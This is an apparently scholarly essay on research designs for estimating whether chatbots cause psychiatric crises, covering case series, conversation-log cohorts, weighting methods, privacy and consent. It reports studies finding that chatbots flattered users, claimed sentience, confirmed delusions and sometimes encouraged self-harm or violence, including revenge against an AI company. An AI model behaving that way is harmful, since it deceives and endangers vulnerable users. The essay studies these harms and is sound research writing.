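Suppose person A's exposure begins on day 50, person B's begins on day 120, and the effect of each exposure lasts 40 days. The researchers count each person's events in both 40-day periods. In the invented example below, B's usual event rate is three times A's, everyone's rate doubles from the first period to the second, and exposure doubles the rate.

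| | Days 50 to 90 | Days 120 to 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | Exposed: 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | Unexposed: 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Person B | Unexposed: 3 × 1 = 3 | Exposed: 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |

Multiplying the two exposed rates gives 24, and multiplying the two unexposed rates gives 6. Dividing 24 by 6 gives 4 and cancels out the differences between people and between periods, because each person and each period appears once in each product. The effect of exposure appears twice in the first product and not at all in the second, so 4 is the square of the rate ratio, and the rate ratio is 2.

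Researchers see only actual events, not rates, and most people have no event in a given period. They therefore average the products over a large number of pairs before dividing:

rate ratio = √(average product of exposed counts / average product of unexposed counts).

Denz and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the exposure and the outcome each rose and fell over time, but not together, as happens with flu vaccination and flu. With 10,000 people and a true rate ratio of 2.5, the standard case series gave a typical estimate of about 1.6. The new design gave about 2.3, as did a case series with a sufficiently flexible adjustment for time. An adjustment that was too rigid was little better than no adjustment. Because the new design uses pairing, researchers don't have to guess how flexible the adjustment should be.

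The new design needs a lot of data, however. It gave no finite estimate in 73 of those 1,000 simulations, usually because too few pairs had events in the right periods. With 5,000 people, no time trends and no true effect, it failed to give one in 601 of 1,000. Psychiatric crises are rare, so this could be a serious problem.

The design also assumes that the time trend is the same for everyone, that the effect is temporary and equally strong in everyone, and that earlier events do not affect the exposure. It can't adjust for anything else that changes within a person. If A is manic on days 50 to 90 and B on days 120 to 160, and both use the chatbot because they are manic, the mania raises the event rate in both people's exposed periods, and the design can't distinguish this from an effect of the chatbot.

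### An exposure that users do not choose

Heavy use is a poor exposure for these designs because people's mental state affects how much they use a chatbot. A change of model version is much easier to defend as an exposure, because the company doesn't time it according to any one user's mental state. If a company replaces a cautious model with a more validating one, manic episodes among its users should be about as common in the weeks before the change as in the weeks after it, apart from any effect of the new version and ordinary trends over time.

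Researchers would count a person as exposed from the day the company assigned the validating version to their account until the day it withdrew that version, regardless of how much they used it. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington suggest a similar approach for vaccines, using the date of the appointment instead of the date of the injection. Someone who stopped using the chatbot after a crisis would still count as exposed until the version was withdrawn, so the crisis could not change their exposure. People who hardly used the chatbot during that time would dilute the ratio, but the company could act on the result.

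This definition even lets researchers study suicides with a case series. They normally can't include exposures after death, but Whitaker and colleagues' tutorial notes exceptions such as environmental exposures. Like air pollution on a given day, the version a company would have assigned to an account doesn't depend on whether the person died the week before.

The dates still have to differ between users. If a company switches everyone on the same day, the effect of the new version is mixed up with anything else that changed that day, such as press coverage or the start of a school term. The symmetric pair design could not then form any pairs. Patients who used a different company's chatbot could help show the background trend, but only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. A permanent switch is also a problem because all of a person's exposed time comes after all of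 their unexposed time. The best case would be a version that the company released to different accounts in different weeks and later withdrew. If the company had chosen the accounts at random, researchers could compare the groups directly, as in a trial, but the self-controlled analysis would still be useful if they had records only for people who had a crisis.

Suitable outcomes are sudden and have a reliable date, such as emergency visits for mania, suicide attempts and admissions for an acute crisis. First diagnoses of schizophrenia are unsuitable because the illness may have started more than a year earlier. Delusions that grew over months are also unsuitable, unless chat histories or interviews can date the change. Researchers should treat the first few weeks after the version's withdrawal as a separate period, since someone who became convinced of a delusion just before the withdrawal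 might not reach a hospital until later.

Researchers would need the company to provide the dates for each account, just as they would need its data for the emulated trial of two models. They would also need many more cases if the version was short-lived. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, they would need about 540 admissions if the validating version ran for only one week of a year, compared with about 90 if it ran for 60 days.

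## Cohorts built from conversation logs

Conversation logs contain what both the user and the chatbot wrote, which researchers can't learn from the model version on an account. Many logs also include the time of each message. Researchers can use them to check whether the user or the chatbot first raised an implausible idea, which few people could reliably remember after 20,000 messages. Logs can also reveal habits that people underreport. Someone who sent a message every half hour from midnight to 6 a.m. barely slept that night, although a night without messages doesn't mean they slept well.

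### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers recruited some participants through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. One person's log accounted for almost a third of the messages, while the shortest log had 125.

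The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts." Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's coding, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. The model's agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the humans.

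Averaged across participants, the chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues report that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy in one part of the paper, and more than 80% in another. In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, as in "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their own messages, and all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

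Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same relative point. They continued for over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but Moore and colleagues point out that they could also result from heavy use. Someone already in love with a chatbot is likely both to draw out romantic replies and to keep the conversation going.

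Two researchers checked every message the software had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal statements | After violent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
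| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of violent statements that the chatbot encouraged as 17%, not 33.3%. In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and taking revenge afterward.

Such replies clearly occur, but their frequency is uncertain. Only three participants made five or more suicidal statements, and only two made five or more violent ones, so a few people largely determine these percentages. The software also coded the chatbot's replies, often wrongly. The researchers checked ten replies it had flagged as facilitating violence and ten it had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and confirmed three in each group.

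Some codes were much more reliable than others. The researchers confirmed 13 of 14 messages flagged for claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 flagged for grand significance, so the true share of grand-significance messages may be well below 37.5%. The overall kappa also somewhat overstates agreement, because the researchers drew half of the test messages from those the software had flagged. Among the 280 messages they chose at random, kappa fell to 0.448, and they confirmed only 19 of 49 flags.

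### Why a sample of harmed users cannot give a risk

To estimate a risk, researchers need to know how many people had the same exposure and stayed well. Suppose chatbots claim to be sentient in 90% of harmed users' logs. If they also do so in 90% of other users' logs, the claims are not associated with harm. If they do so in only 10%, the odds of finding such a claim are 81 times as high among harmed users. Moore and colleagues' data fit either case because they include no unharmed users.

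Comparing these logs with ordinary ones would also be difficult because longer logs are more likely to contain any given chatbot behavior. If a chatbot claims to be sentient in one reply out of 1,000, regardless of the user, about 1% of people with ten replies will have seen such a claim, compared with over 99% of people with 5,000. Researchers could compare only logs of similar length, but this would hide some of the harm if claims of sentience harm people partly by keeping them in the conversation.

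### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same 19 people's logs for signs that the chatbot influenced the user. It tested whether delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict delusional messages from the user, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. Economists call this predictive relationship *Granger causality*, although it does not prove a cause.

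Mehta and colleagues modeled each delusional message as having an influence that fades over the following turns. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's delusional messages also predicted further delusional messages from the chatbot, an effect that took 2.5 turns to halve. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

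The results are consistent with a feedback loop, but a chatbot's message can predict the user's next one without influencing it. Suppose the chatbot has no influence on the user, and half of all conversations are delusional throughout. Software flags 80% of messages from either side in the delusional conversations and 10% in the others. If the user's last message was not flagged but the chatbot's reply was, the chance that the user's next message is flagged is 55%. If neither was flagged, it is 13%. The chance is higher after a flagged reply only because the conversation is more likely to be one of the delusional ones.

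Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem by using the whole earlier conversation, but they can't remove it if the user's conviction changes partway through for some other reason. Their software also read the preceding messages before labeling each one, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. They acknowledge that their method cannot rule out unmeasured causes and that their model treats every label as correct.

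### Logs from the companies

Chatbot companies also have the logs of people who came to no harm. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on an early analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection without any human reading the text. They also ran a randomized trial and surveyed users in November 2024, receiving 4,076 responses.

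Most people rarely had emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Survey respondents who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were measuring something real. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional conversations became less common or stayed about as common for most users, but became more common for a small minority.

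Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increases. They also recorded no psychiatric diagnoses or admissions, and their data predate the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at false beliefs, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Claude models rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's view of reality as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusional belief or made up information.

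The team rated 0.076% of conversations severe, or about 1,100. In some of these, Claude replied to stories of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED." In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship. The team looked for such signs in conversations rated moderate as well as severe, so this group is not simply a subset of the severe cases. The true share may be higher than 0.048%, since people can act on a belief without telling the chatbot.

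More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Because one level separates moderate from severe, the 0.076% figure could still be quite inaccurate.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for any of the harms studied rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model version, because the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

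Privacy restrictions limited the team to single transcripts. If a man became convinced of a conspiracy on Monday and entered a hospital on Friday, the team could count the conversation but not the admission. Moore and colleagues have data on users with known harm but no comparison group, while the company studies cover many users but lack medical outcomes.

### How belief and replies affect each other

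Even a study with both would have trouble separating the chatbot's effect from the user's state of mind. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that his neighbors may be sending him signals, and the chatbot agrees. By Tuesday, partly because of that reply, he is more convinced and asks what the signals mean, which makes another agreeable reply more likely. His stronger conviction mediates the effect of Monday's reply on his risk of a crisis, but it also confounds the effect of Tuesday's reply because it influences both that reply and the risk.

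*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this *intermediate confounding*. An invented example with 20,000 new users shows why an ordinary regression cannot handle it. In week 1, the chatbot validates the implausible ideas of half the users, for reasons unrelated to their health. The arrows show what happens next:

- Validation in week 1 → strong belief: 50% of validated users develop one, compared with 20% of the others.
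- Strong belief → validation in week 2: the chatbot validates 80% of users with a strong belief and 20% of the others.
- Strong belief → crisis: the risk is 10% with a strong belief and 1% without.

Validation in week 2 has no further effect on the risk of a crisis. If the chatbot validated everyone in both weeks, half would develop a strong belief, and the risk would be 5.5%. If it validated nobody, the risk would be 2.8%. The true effect of constant validation is therefore to raise the risk by 2.7 percentage points.

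| | People | Crises | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated in both weeks, strong belief | 4,000 | 400 | 1.25 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Validated in both weeks, no strong belief | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Never validated, strong belief | 400 | 40 | 5 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Never validated, no strong belief | 6,400 | 64 | 1.25 | 8,000 | 80 |

If researchers run a regression that ignores belief, they compare 410 crises among 5,000 people (8.2%) with 104 among 6,800 (1.5%), and the difference of 6.7 points is far too large. If they adjust for belief, they estimate no effect, because the two groups have identical risks among people with the same belief. They have to adjust for belief to estimate the effect of week 2, but doing so removes the effect of week 1.

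The adjusted regression could even make validation look protective if an undiagnosed illness causes some of the strong beliefs, as in the earlier example of suspicious light users.

### Marginal structural models and the g-formula

Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduced a solution that weights people as an emulated trial does, but at each point in time, using their history up to then. In week 2, the chatbot validated 80% of strong believers, so each strong believer it validated counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people. It validated only 20% of the others, so each of the others it validated counts as five. Week 1 needs no correction because both groups had the same chance of validation.

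After weighting, the risk of crisis is 5.5% among people validated in both weeks and 2.8% among people never validated, which are the correct values. A *marginal structural model*, which researchers fit to the weighted data, describes how the outcome depends on the exposure.

The *g-formula* gives the same answer by predicting each step in order. Half of the people validated in week 1 develop a strong belief. Those who are validated again in week 2 have a 10% risk if they have a strong belief and a 1% risk if they don't. The predicted risk under constant validation is

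0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

The calculation uses 50%, the share of people who were strong believers after validation in week 1. Among people whom the chatbot validated in both weeks, the share is 80%, because the chatbot is more likely to validate strong believers. With many weeks and variables, researchers use a regression model to predict each step.

HIV research shows how much the choice of method can matter. Doctors tend to treat patients with low counts of CD4 immune cells, and the treatment then affects those counts. Sterne's *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study* gives results for the early HIV drug zidovudine. Patients taking it died at 3.6 times the rate of others. Standard adjustment for initial CD4 count and other factors lowered the ratio to 2.3, and a marginal structural model lowered it to 0.7, which suggests that the drug was beneficial.

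Both methods depend on what *gfoRmula* calls untestable assumptions. The main one is that researchers have measured every important confounder at every step, including the strength of the user's belief. Fresh and Shin call the version for conversations *sequential history ignorability*, which means that among conversations with the same history, nothing else affects both the next reply and the outcome. They doubt that this holds in practice, because a transcript may not capture the user's changing beliefs and engagement.

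That objection is weaker if researchers have everything the model received. A doctor may notice that a patient looks ill without writing it down, but a text chatbot can respond only to its input. If two users produce exactly the same input, their hidden illnesses cannot affect the replies they get. The input includes the company's instructions, memories from earlier chats and any account information. Moore and colleagues worked without some of this because they excluded the hidden messages in ChatGPT's exported logs from their analysis.

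A company could rerun the same model on a saved conversation 100 times and count how often it validates the user. That would give the probability needed for weighting without guessing about the user. If all 100 replies validated the belief, the logs would probably contain no usable comparison at that point. The company would have to keep its old models. Researchers would also have to count the first reply the user received, because users can ask for another if they dislike it.

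Extreme weights are another problem. If the chatbot validates 99% of strong believers, each one it doesn't validate counts as 100 people, and a single crisis among them could change the result. Weights also multiply with each reply. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of validating someone in each reply and always does, that person's weight is about 87 after 20 replies and almost five billion after 100. Researchers would need to group replies into days or weeks, or compare smaller changes in the model's behavior.

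Even with good weights, researchers may not be able to separate the effect of validation from that of longer or warmer replies. Fresh and Shin point out that even randomizing whole messages would not separate them. Researchers could also code length and warmth, but they can code only the features they think of.

### Following every new user

A study to estimate the risk would start with users before anyone knows who will become ill. Researchers could invite everyone in one region who opens an account with a chatbot company over six months, and follow the consenting users for a year. New users are useful because a person's first message is the only one that no earlier reply could have influenced, at least if they haven't used another chatbot.

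The researchers would identify each message in which a user states an implausible belief and code whether the chatbot endorses it, questions it or changes the subject. The man who asks about his neighbors would have many such messages, and the woman who asks for recipes would have none. The coders, human or automated, should not know who later had a crisis. One set of coders should judge the user's belief without seeing the chatbot's replies, and a different set should judge the replies. Otherwise the coding could create some of the statistical dependence that the study is meant to detect.

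Health records would supply the outcomes, such as psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and the date of the first symptoms where doctors recorded it. At Jongsma and colleagues' rate, a million new users would have about 266 first psychotic episodes in a year. Researchers could code the logs of those 266 people and a random 2,660 of the others, rather than all million, then weight the second group to represent everyone who stayed well.

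Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have announced that they plan to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness to their histories and treatment records, partly to find markers that could predict a crisis. A marker can predict a crisis without causing it, so a company could use it to offer help even if the chatbot did no harm. But a study of patients alone cannot estimate how often chatbot users become ill.

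### Coding errors and missing chats

Errors in coding belief can undo the benefit of weighting. In the example with 20,000 users, suppose the software misses 20% of people with a strong belief and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The weighted risks would then be 7.3% and 1.8%, giving an estimated effect of 5.4 percentage points, twice the true effect. Mehta and colleagues' software also missed about 20% of delusional user messages. Combining many messages from each person would help. Researchers could also code a random sample by hand to measure the errors and correct for them.

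That sample should include people with and without a crisis, because the software may make more mistakes with unusual language. Longer logs are also more likely to contain a false flag. If software wrongly flags one message in 1,000, about 10% of logs with 100 messages will contain at least one false flag, as will over 99% of logs with 5,000. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias when one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation. Researchers should therefore compare rates per message.

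Deleted chats are hard to replace. Someone who recovers from a delusion may delete the conversations out of embarrassment, and a worried relative may delete them during the crisis. The most important messages would then be missing from the logs of the people who were most ill. Researchers can avoid this by getting people's consent to copy their messages as they write them. If that is impossible, the chatbot company could report how many messages each person deleted and when.

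Many people use several chatbots. Suppose a woman leaves a cautious chatbot because it questions her beliefs, moves to a more agreeable one and has a crisis. A study with only the first company's logs would wrongly attribute her crisis to the cautious chatbot. Researchers could ask participants for their logs from every service, or at least ask each month which services they use.

Relying on volunteers to donate past logs can produce an association where none exists. Suppose the chatbot validated half of 100 people who had a crisis and half of 10,000 who didn't. If logs are donated by 40% of the validated people who had a crisis, 10% of the others who had one, and 5% of everyone else, the donors will include 20 validated and 5 unvalidated people who had a crisis, and 250 validated and 250 unvalidated people who didn't. The odds ratio among donors is 4, although the true ratio is 1. Inviting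 people before anyone becomes ill prevents this, though people who are already suspicious may still refuse. The company could compare the usage of those who join and those who don't.

### Who controls access

The companies decide who can study their logs and how. OpenAI linked its classifier results to individual accounts for three months, so following users over time is technically possible. Anthropic's study did not do this. Neither company has to tell outsiders which analyses it ran but did not publish.

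Outside researchers may not need the transcripts for every analysis. Mehta and colleagues' model uses only a yes-or-no label for each message, and they plan to release those labels without the transcripts. But researchers can't check whether the labels are right from the labels alone, so a few approved people would still need to read a random sample of the transcripts.

Linking logs to health records also risks revealing to the company which of its users entered a psychiatric hospital. To prevent this, a separate organization could combine the company's coded data with the hospital's outcomes and remove the names before researchers see either. The company would supply data without receiving anyone's medical history.

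Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful events through secure repositories, including borderline cases that nobody reported as harmful. The borderline cases would add useful information on early warning signs, but researchers would still need a random sample of ordinary users to estimate a risk. They also want companies to publish their safety results whatever they find. Access agreements should require this before the analysis begins, because a company could otherwise allow ten studies and release only the most reassuring one.

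## Consent and the duty to act when researchers read private conversations

Researchers who study conversation logs don't expose anyone to a validating chatbot, but they may read things that users have never told another person. One log can hold a user's diagnosis, a confession of theft and the details of a sister's abortion, even though the sister never agreed to the disclosure or the research. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites analyses of public chat collections that found health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in four countries.

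A leak could cost someone a job or a marriage, so observation needs ethical review too.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar traits, then asked a language model to infer those traits from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It misclassified half of the women as men. Even when such inferences are correct, knowing that someone is a young Brazilian is not enough to identify them.

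Linking a conversation to a particular person is a more serious threat. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous conversations to users whose earlier chats they already had. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of users in a more general collection. At that setting, they also wrongly matched 10% of the users who weren't in their records. Rewriting the messages to disguise their style barely helped. The attack requires a person's earlier chats, which the chatbot company has and most outsiders don't.

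But outsiders can search the internet. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built an AI agent that identified, with high precision, participants in a set of published interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that named someone from anonymized ChatGPT logs by combining clues about location, research topic and career. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people, but a single success shows only that this can happen, not how often.

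People with delusions may be especially easy to identify from their chat logs. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000 messages each, and some of the participants had appeared in prominent news stories. Anyone who had read an article about a man's supposedly revolutionary formula might recognize his chats even without his name. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details before their analysis and decided not to release the full logs.

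### Three ways to get permission

| | Waiver for existing records | Donated logs | Company analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | A board, instead of the patients | The user or a relative | The user, by accepting the terms of service |
| Outside ethical review | Yes | Yes | Often none |
| Who is missing | People whose doctors never wrote about a chatbot | People who won't share their chats | Users of other companies' chatbots |

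US rules make consent the default, but HHS's *Attachment D*, from an advisory committee to the Department of Health and Human Services, explains that they allow waivers for research where that default would be inappropriate. Under 45 CFR 46.116, in the HHS (2021) edition, a board can waive consent if:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
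3. They could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. People will receive relevant information afterward, whenever appropriate.

Vanderbilt's board granted Bergson and colleagues a waiver to analyze data that the hospital had already collected. Asking more than 200,000 patients for consent would have been very difficult.

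A waiver for full chat transcripts would be harder to justify. Patients expect doctors to take notes, but few people expect a psychiatrist to read their chatbot conversations. Users could be identified from the transcripts, so it is doubtful that the research would pose only "minimal risk." A company could also ask every user for consent with a message on the screen. Researchers could reply that the most distrustful users would refuse, which would bias the results. That is a good scientific reason for a waiver, but the waiver would also override the people most likely to object.

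Some studies are exempt from the consent requirement. One exemption covers publicly available information, which could include chats that users shared through a public link without expecting strangers to find them. Another covers information that researchers record without identifying anyone, as long as they never contact or re-identify those people. A team that relies on this second exemption therefore cannot contact someone in danger to offer help.

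Donation gives users the most control. Moore and colleagues had board approval for their survey, and with the users' consent, the Human Line Project removed identifiers from the logs it supplied. People who don't report harm can also donate. Zaman and Garimella had board approval to recruit 1,057 ordinary users through a paid-work platform, and paid them more than the local minimum wage for their complete ChatGPT histories.

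Companies have far more data and can limit how much of it anyone reads. OpenAI used automated classifiers for its study with MIT, and Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying conversations while protecting privacy. But a user who accepted the terms of service to get help with a recipe has not decided whether to take part in psychiatric research.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. A message about hearing voices can count as health data even if no doctor ever sees it. One exception is explicit consent, which users would rarely give by accepting general terms of service. Another is scientific research under EU or national law, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. National laws differ, so the same study might need consent in one country but not in another.

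### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including its users' chat histories. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. The company's privacy policy said, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but the proposed terms did not require the buyer to follow that policy or honor requests to delete data. The deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats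 without further consent*, 2026).

The company disputes part of this account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that the winning bidder will keep the platform running, that chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court had also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale.

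Continuity is a reasonable argument for moving the chats, but people wrote them under a promise that no longer holds. Researchers who rely on a company's terms of service face the same problem, because a new owner may change what happens to the data.

Researchers could also make matters worse by creating more sensitive data. Character.AI had attached risk scores to users it flagged, and the attorneys general listed these scores among the sensitive data for sale. A study that labeled each account for delusions or suicidal thoughts would create similar scores. If the company kept them, they could become an asset in its next bankruptcy, so an independent organization should hold the labels and delete them on a fixed date.

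### Minors, people who lack capacity and people who have died

"No child can meaningfully consent to this," the lawyer Madeline Pendley told Giella about the Character.AI sale. US research rules normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. But asking a parent could expose a teenager who has been writing about that parent. Boards can waive parental permission when it would not protect the child, as in cases of abuse. Leaving minors out would protect their privacy, but researchers would then learn nothing about an age group in which psychosis often begins. Researchers who include teenagers should tell them beforehand what would lead the team to call their parents.

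If an adult lacks the capacity to consent, a legally authorized representative can consent for them. A worried relative doesn't automatically have that authority, and a living adult who can decide should be the one to donate the log. Capacity can also change. Two of Moore and colleagues' participants felt a need to share their delusional discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. Someone in that state might donate a log believing that a university will confirm the discovery. Researchers should ask again after the person recovers, and delete the log if the answer is no.

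One participant in the same study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied the end of that log. The US rules on human research protect only living people, which makes such logs legally easier to study. The logs may also be the only detailed record of a person's last hours, and leaving them out would exclude the worst outcomes. But the person may never have wanted their family to read them, and the family may be suing the chatbot company. Researchers could ask the next of kin for permission without showing them the transcript. A cohort study could do better by asking participants at the start what should happen to their chats if they die.

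### When researchers see a crisis coming

Suppose a researcher is reading conversations as people write them. One man has bought pills and chosen a day to take them. A woman has become steadily more certain over three weeks that her chatbot is conscious and that its makers are hunting her.

The case for contacting the man is that he may die, the researcher may be the only person who knows, and a phone call takes little effort. Boards must also ensure, where appropriate, that a study's data are monitored for participants' safety.

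The main arguments against intervening are that the researcher did not cause the danger, promised only to observe, and would spoil the study by stepping in. The Tuskegee syphilis study is a test of the first argument. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama. Its doctors did not cause the disease, but they misled the men about it and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. The comparison is limited, because someone who reads chat logs deceives nobody and blocks no treatment, but it still refutes the idea that researchers may watch preventable harm as long as they did not cause it. The promise only to observe is also a poor excuse, because the researchers wrote the consent form and could have written it to allow intervention.

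Some people fear that contact will itself do harm. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. But the evidence it reviews suggests that discussing suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder did not find the subject distressing. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* likewise cites meta-analyses and reviews in which asking about suicide does not appear to induce it. This evidence is a good reason to ask the man directly. But it comes mostly from people who knew they were talking to a researcher or clinician, not from people who got an unexpected call about their private chats.

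The woman is a harder case. Her belief may pass, she has broken no law, and a phone call can't reliably cure a delusion. Three of Moore and colleagues' participants felt as if they were being watched, and a call from a stranger who had read her messages would give her real evidence of surveillance. Waiting is also risky because treatment for psychosis often comes late. The best answer is probably to ask every participant at enrollment whether a clinician may call if their chats become worrying, and whom else to contact.

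Other projects have helped the people they observed. *Childhood factors associated with suicidal ideation among South African youth* describes a 28-year cohort study in which fieldworkers noted anyone who seemed distressed. Staff reviewed the notes at the end of each day and arranged follow-up care. Online monitoring without consent has been less successful. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released an app that scanned tweets for signs of distress and alerted the writer's followers, but withdrew it within days after complaints about privacy.

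The best argument against promising to intervene is that a study may produce more alerts than its team can check, in which case the team should follow fewer people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 150 people a week in a cohort of 100,000 weekly users. Many flags would also be wrong. Moore and colleagues rejected 15% of their software's suicide flags and 38% of its violence flags, and the share of wrong flags would be higher among ordinary users, who write such messages less often.

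### How contact changes the result

Suppose that, without intervention, 40 of every 1,000 users of a validating chatbot would have a crisis, compared with 20 of every 1,000 users of a questioning one. Researchers call anyone whose messages cross a threshold, and the calls prevent half of the crises that the people called would have had. People tell the validating chatbot more about their beliefs, so researchers call 80% of its users who would have a crisis, but only 50% of such users of the questioning chatbot. Per 1,000 users, the calls prevent 16 crises with the validating chatbot and 5 with the questioning one, leaving 24 and 15. The measured difference is 9 per 1,000, less than half the difference of 20 that would have occurred without the calls.

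Correcting for these calls statistically is difficult. Researchers could use weighting, as in an emulated trial, so that similar people they didn't call stand in for those they did. But if they call everyone who crosses the threshold, no such people exist. They could instead count crossing the threshold as an outcome, alongside actual crises. That would restore the missing cases but add false alarms, probably more of them with the validating chatbot. Participants may also censor themselves or move to another chatbot if they know a clinician might call.

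None of this justifies staying silent, because the study still estimates how two chatbots differ when someone is watching for emergencies. Researchers should state that this is their estimand and report how many people they called in each group.

### Workable safeguards

Retrospective analysis avoids most of the conflict because researchers cannot prevent a crisis that has already happened. It should be the first choice whenever old logs can answer the question. If researchers instead collect new messages every day and leave them unread until the study ends, they are choosing not to know about crises while they might still be able to help. They could screen for emergencies each day and leave the detailed coding until later.

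The protocol should set the thresholds before the first message arrives, so that nobody has to weigh a participant's safety against the data at midnight. For example:

- If someone states a suicide plan, a clinician on call reads the conversation and contacts the person within an hour.
- If someone has a growing delusion and has stopped sleeping or taking medication, a clinician calls the same day.
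- If someone has an unusual belief but shows no sign of danger, an interviewer offers an assessment at the next scheduled contact.

The clinicians should not also analyze the results, and they need more to offer than a hotline number. Many of Moore and colleagues' participants had repeated crises while messaging, which the researchers take as a sign that referrals to crisis lines may not work for everyone. They suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join them directly. The consent form should state when nobody is monitoring, because participants may otherwise expect someone to intervene.

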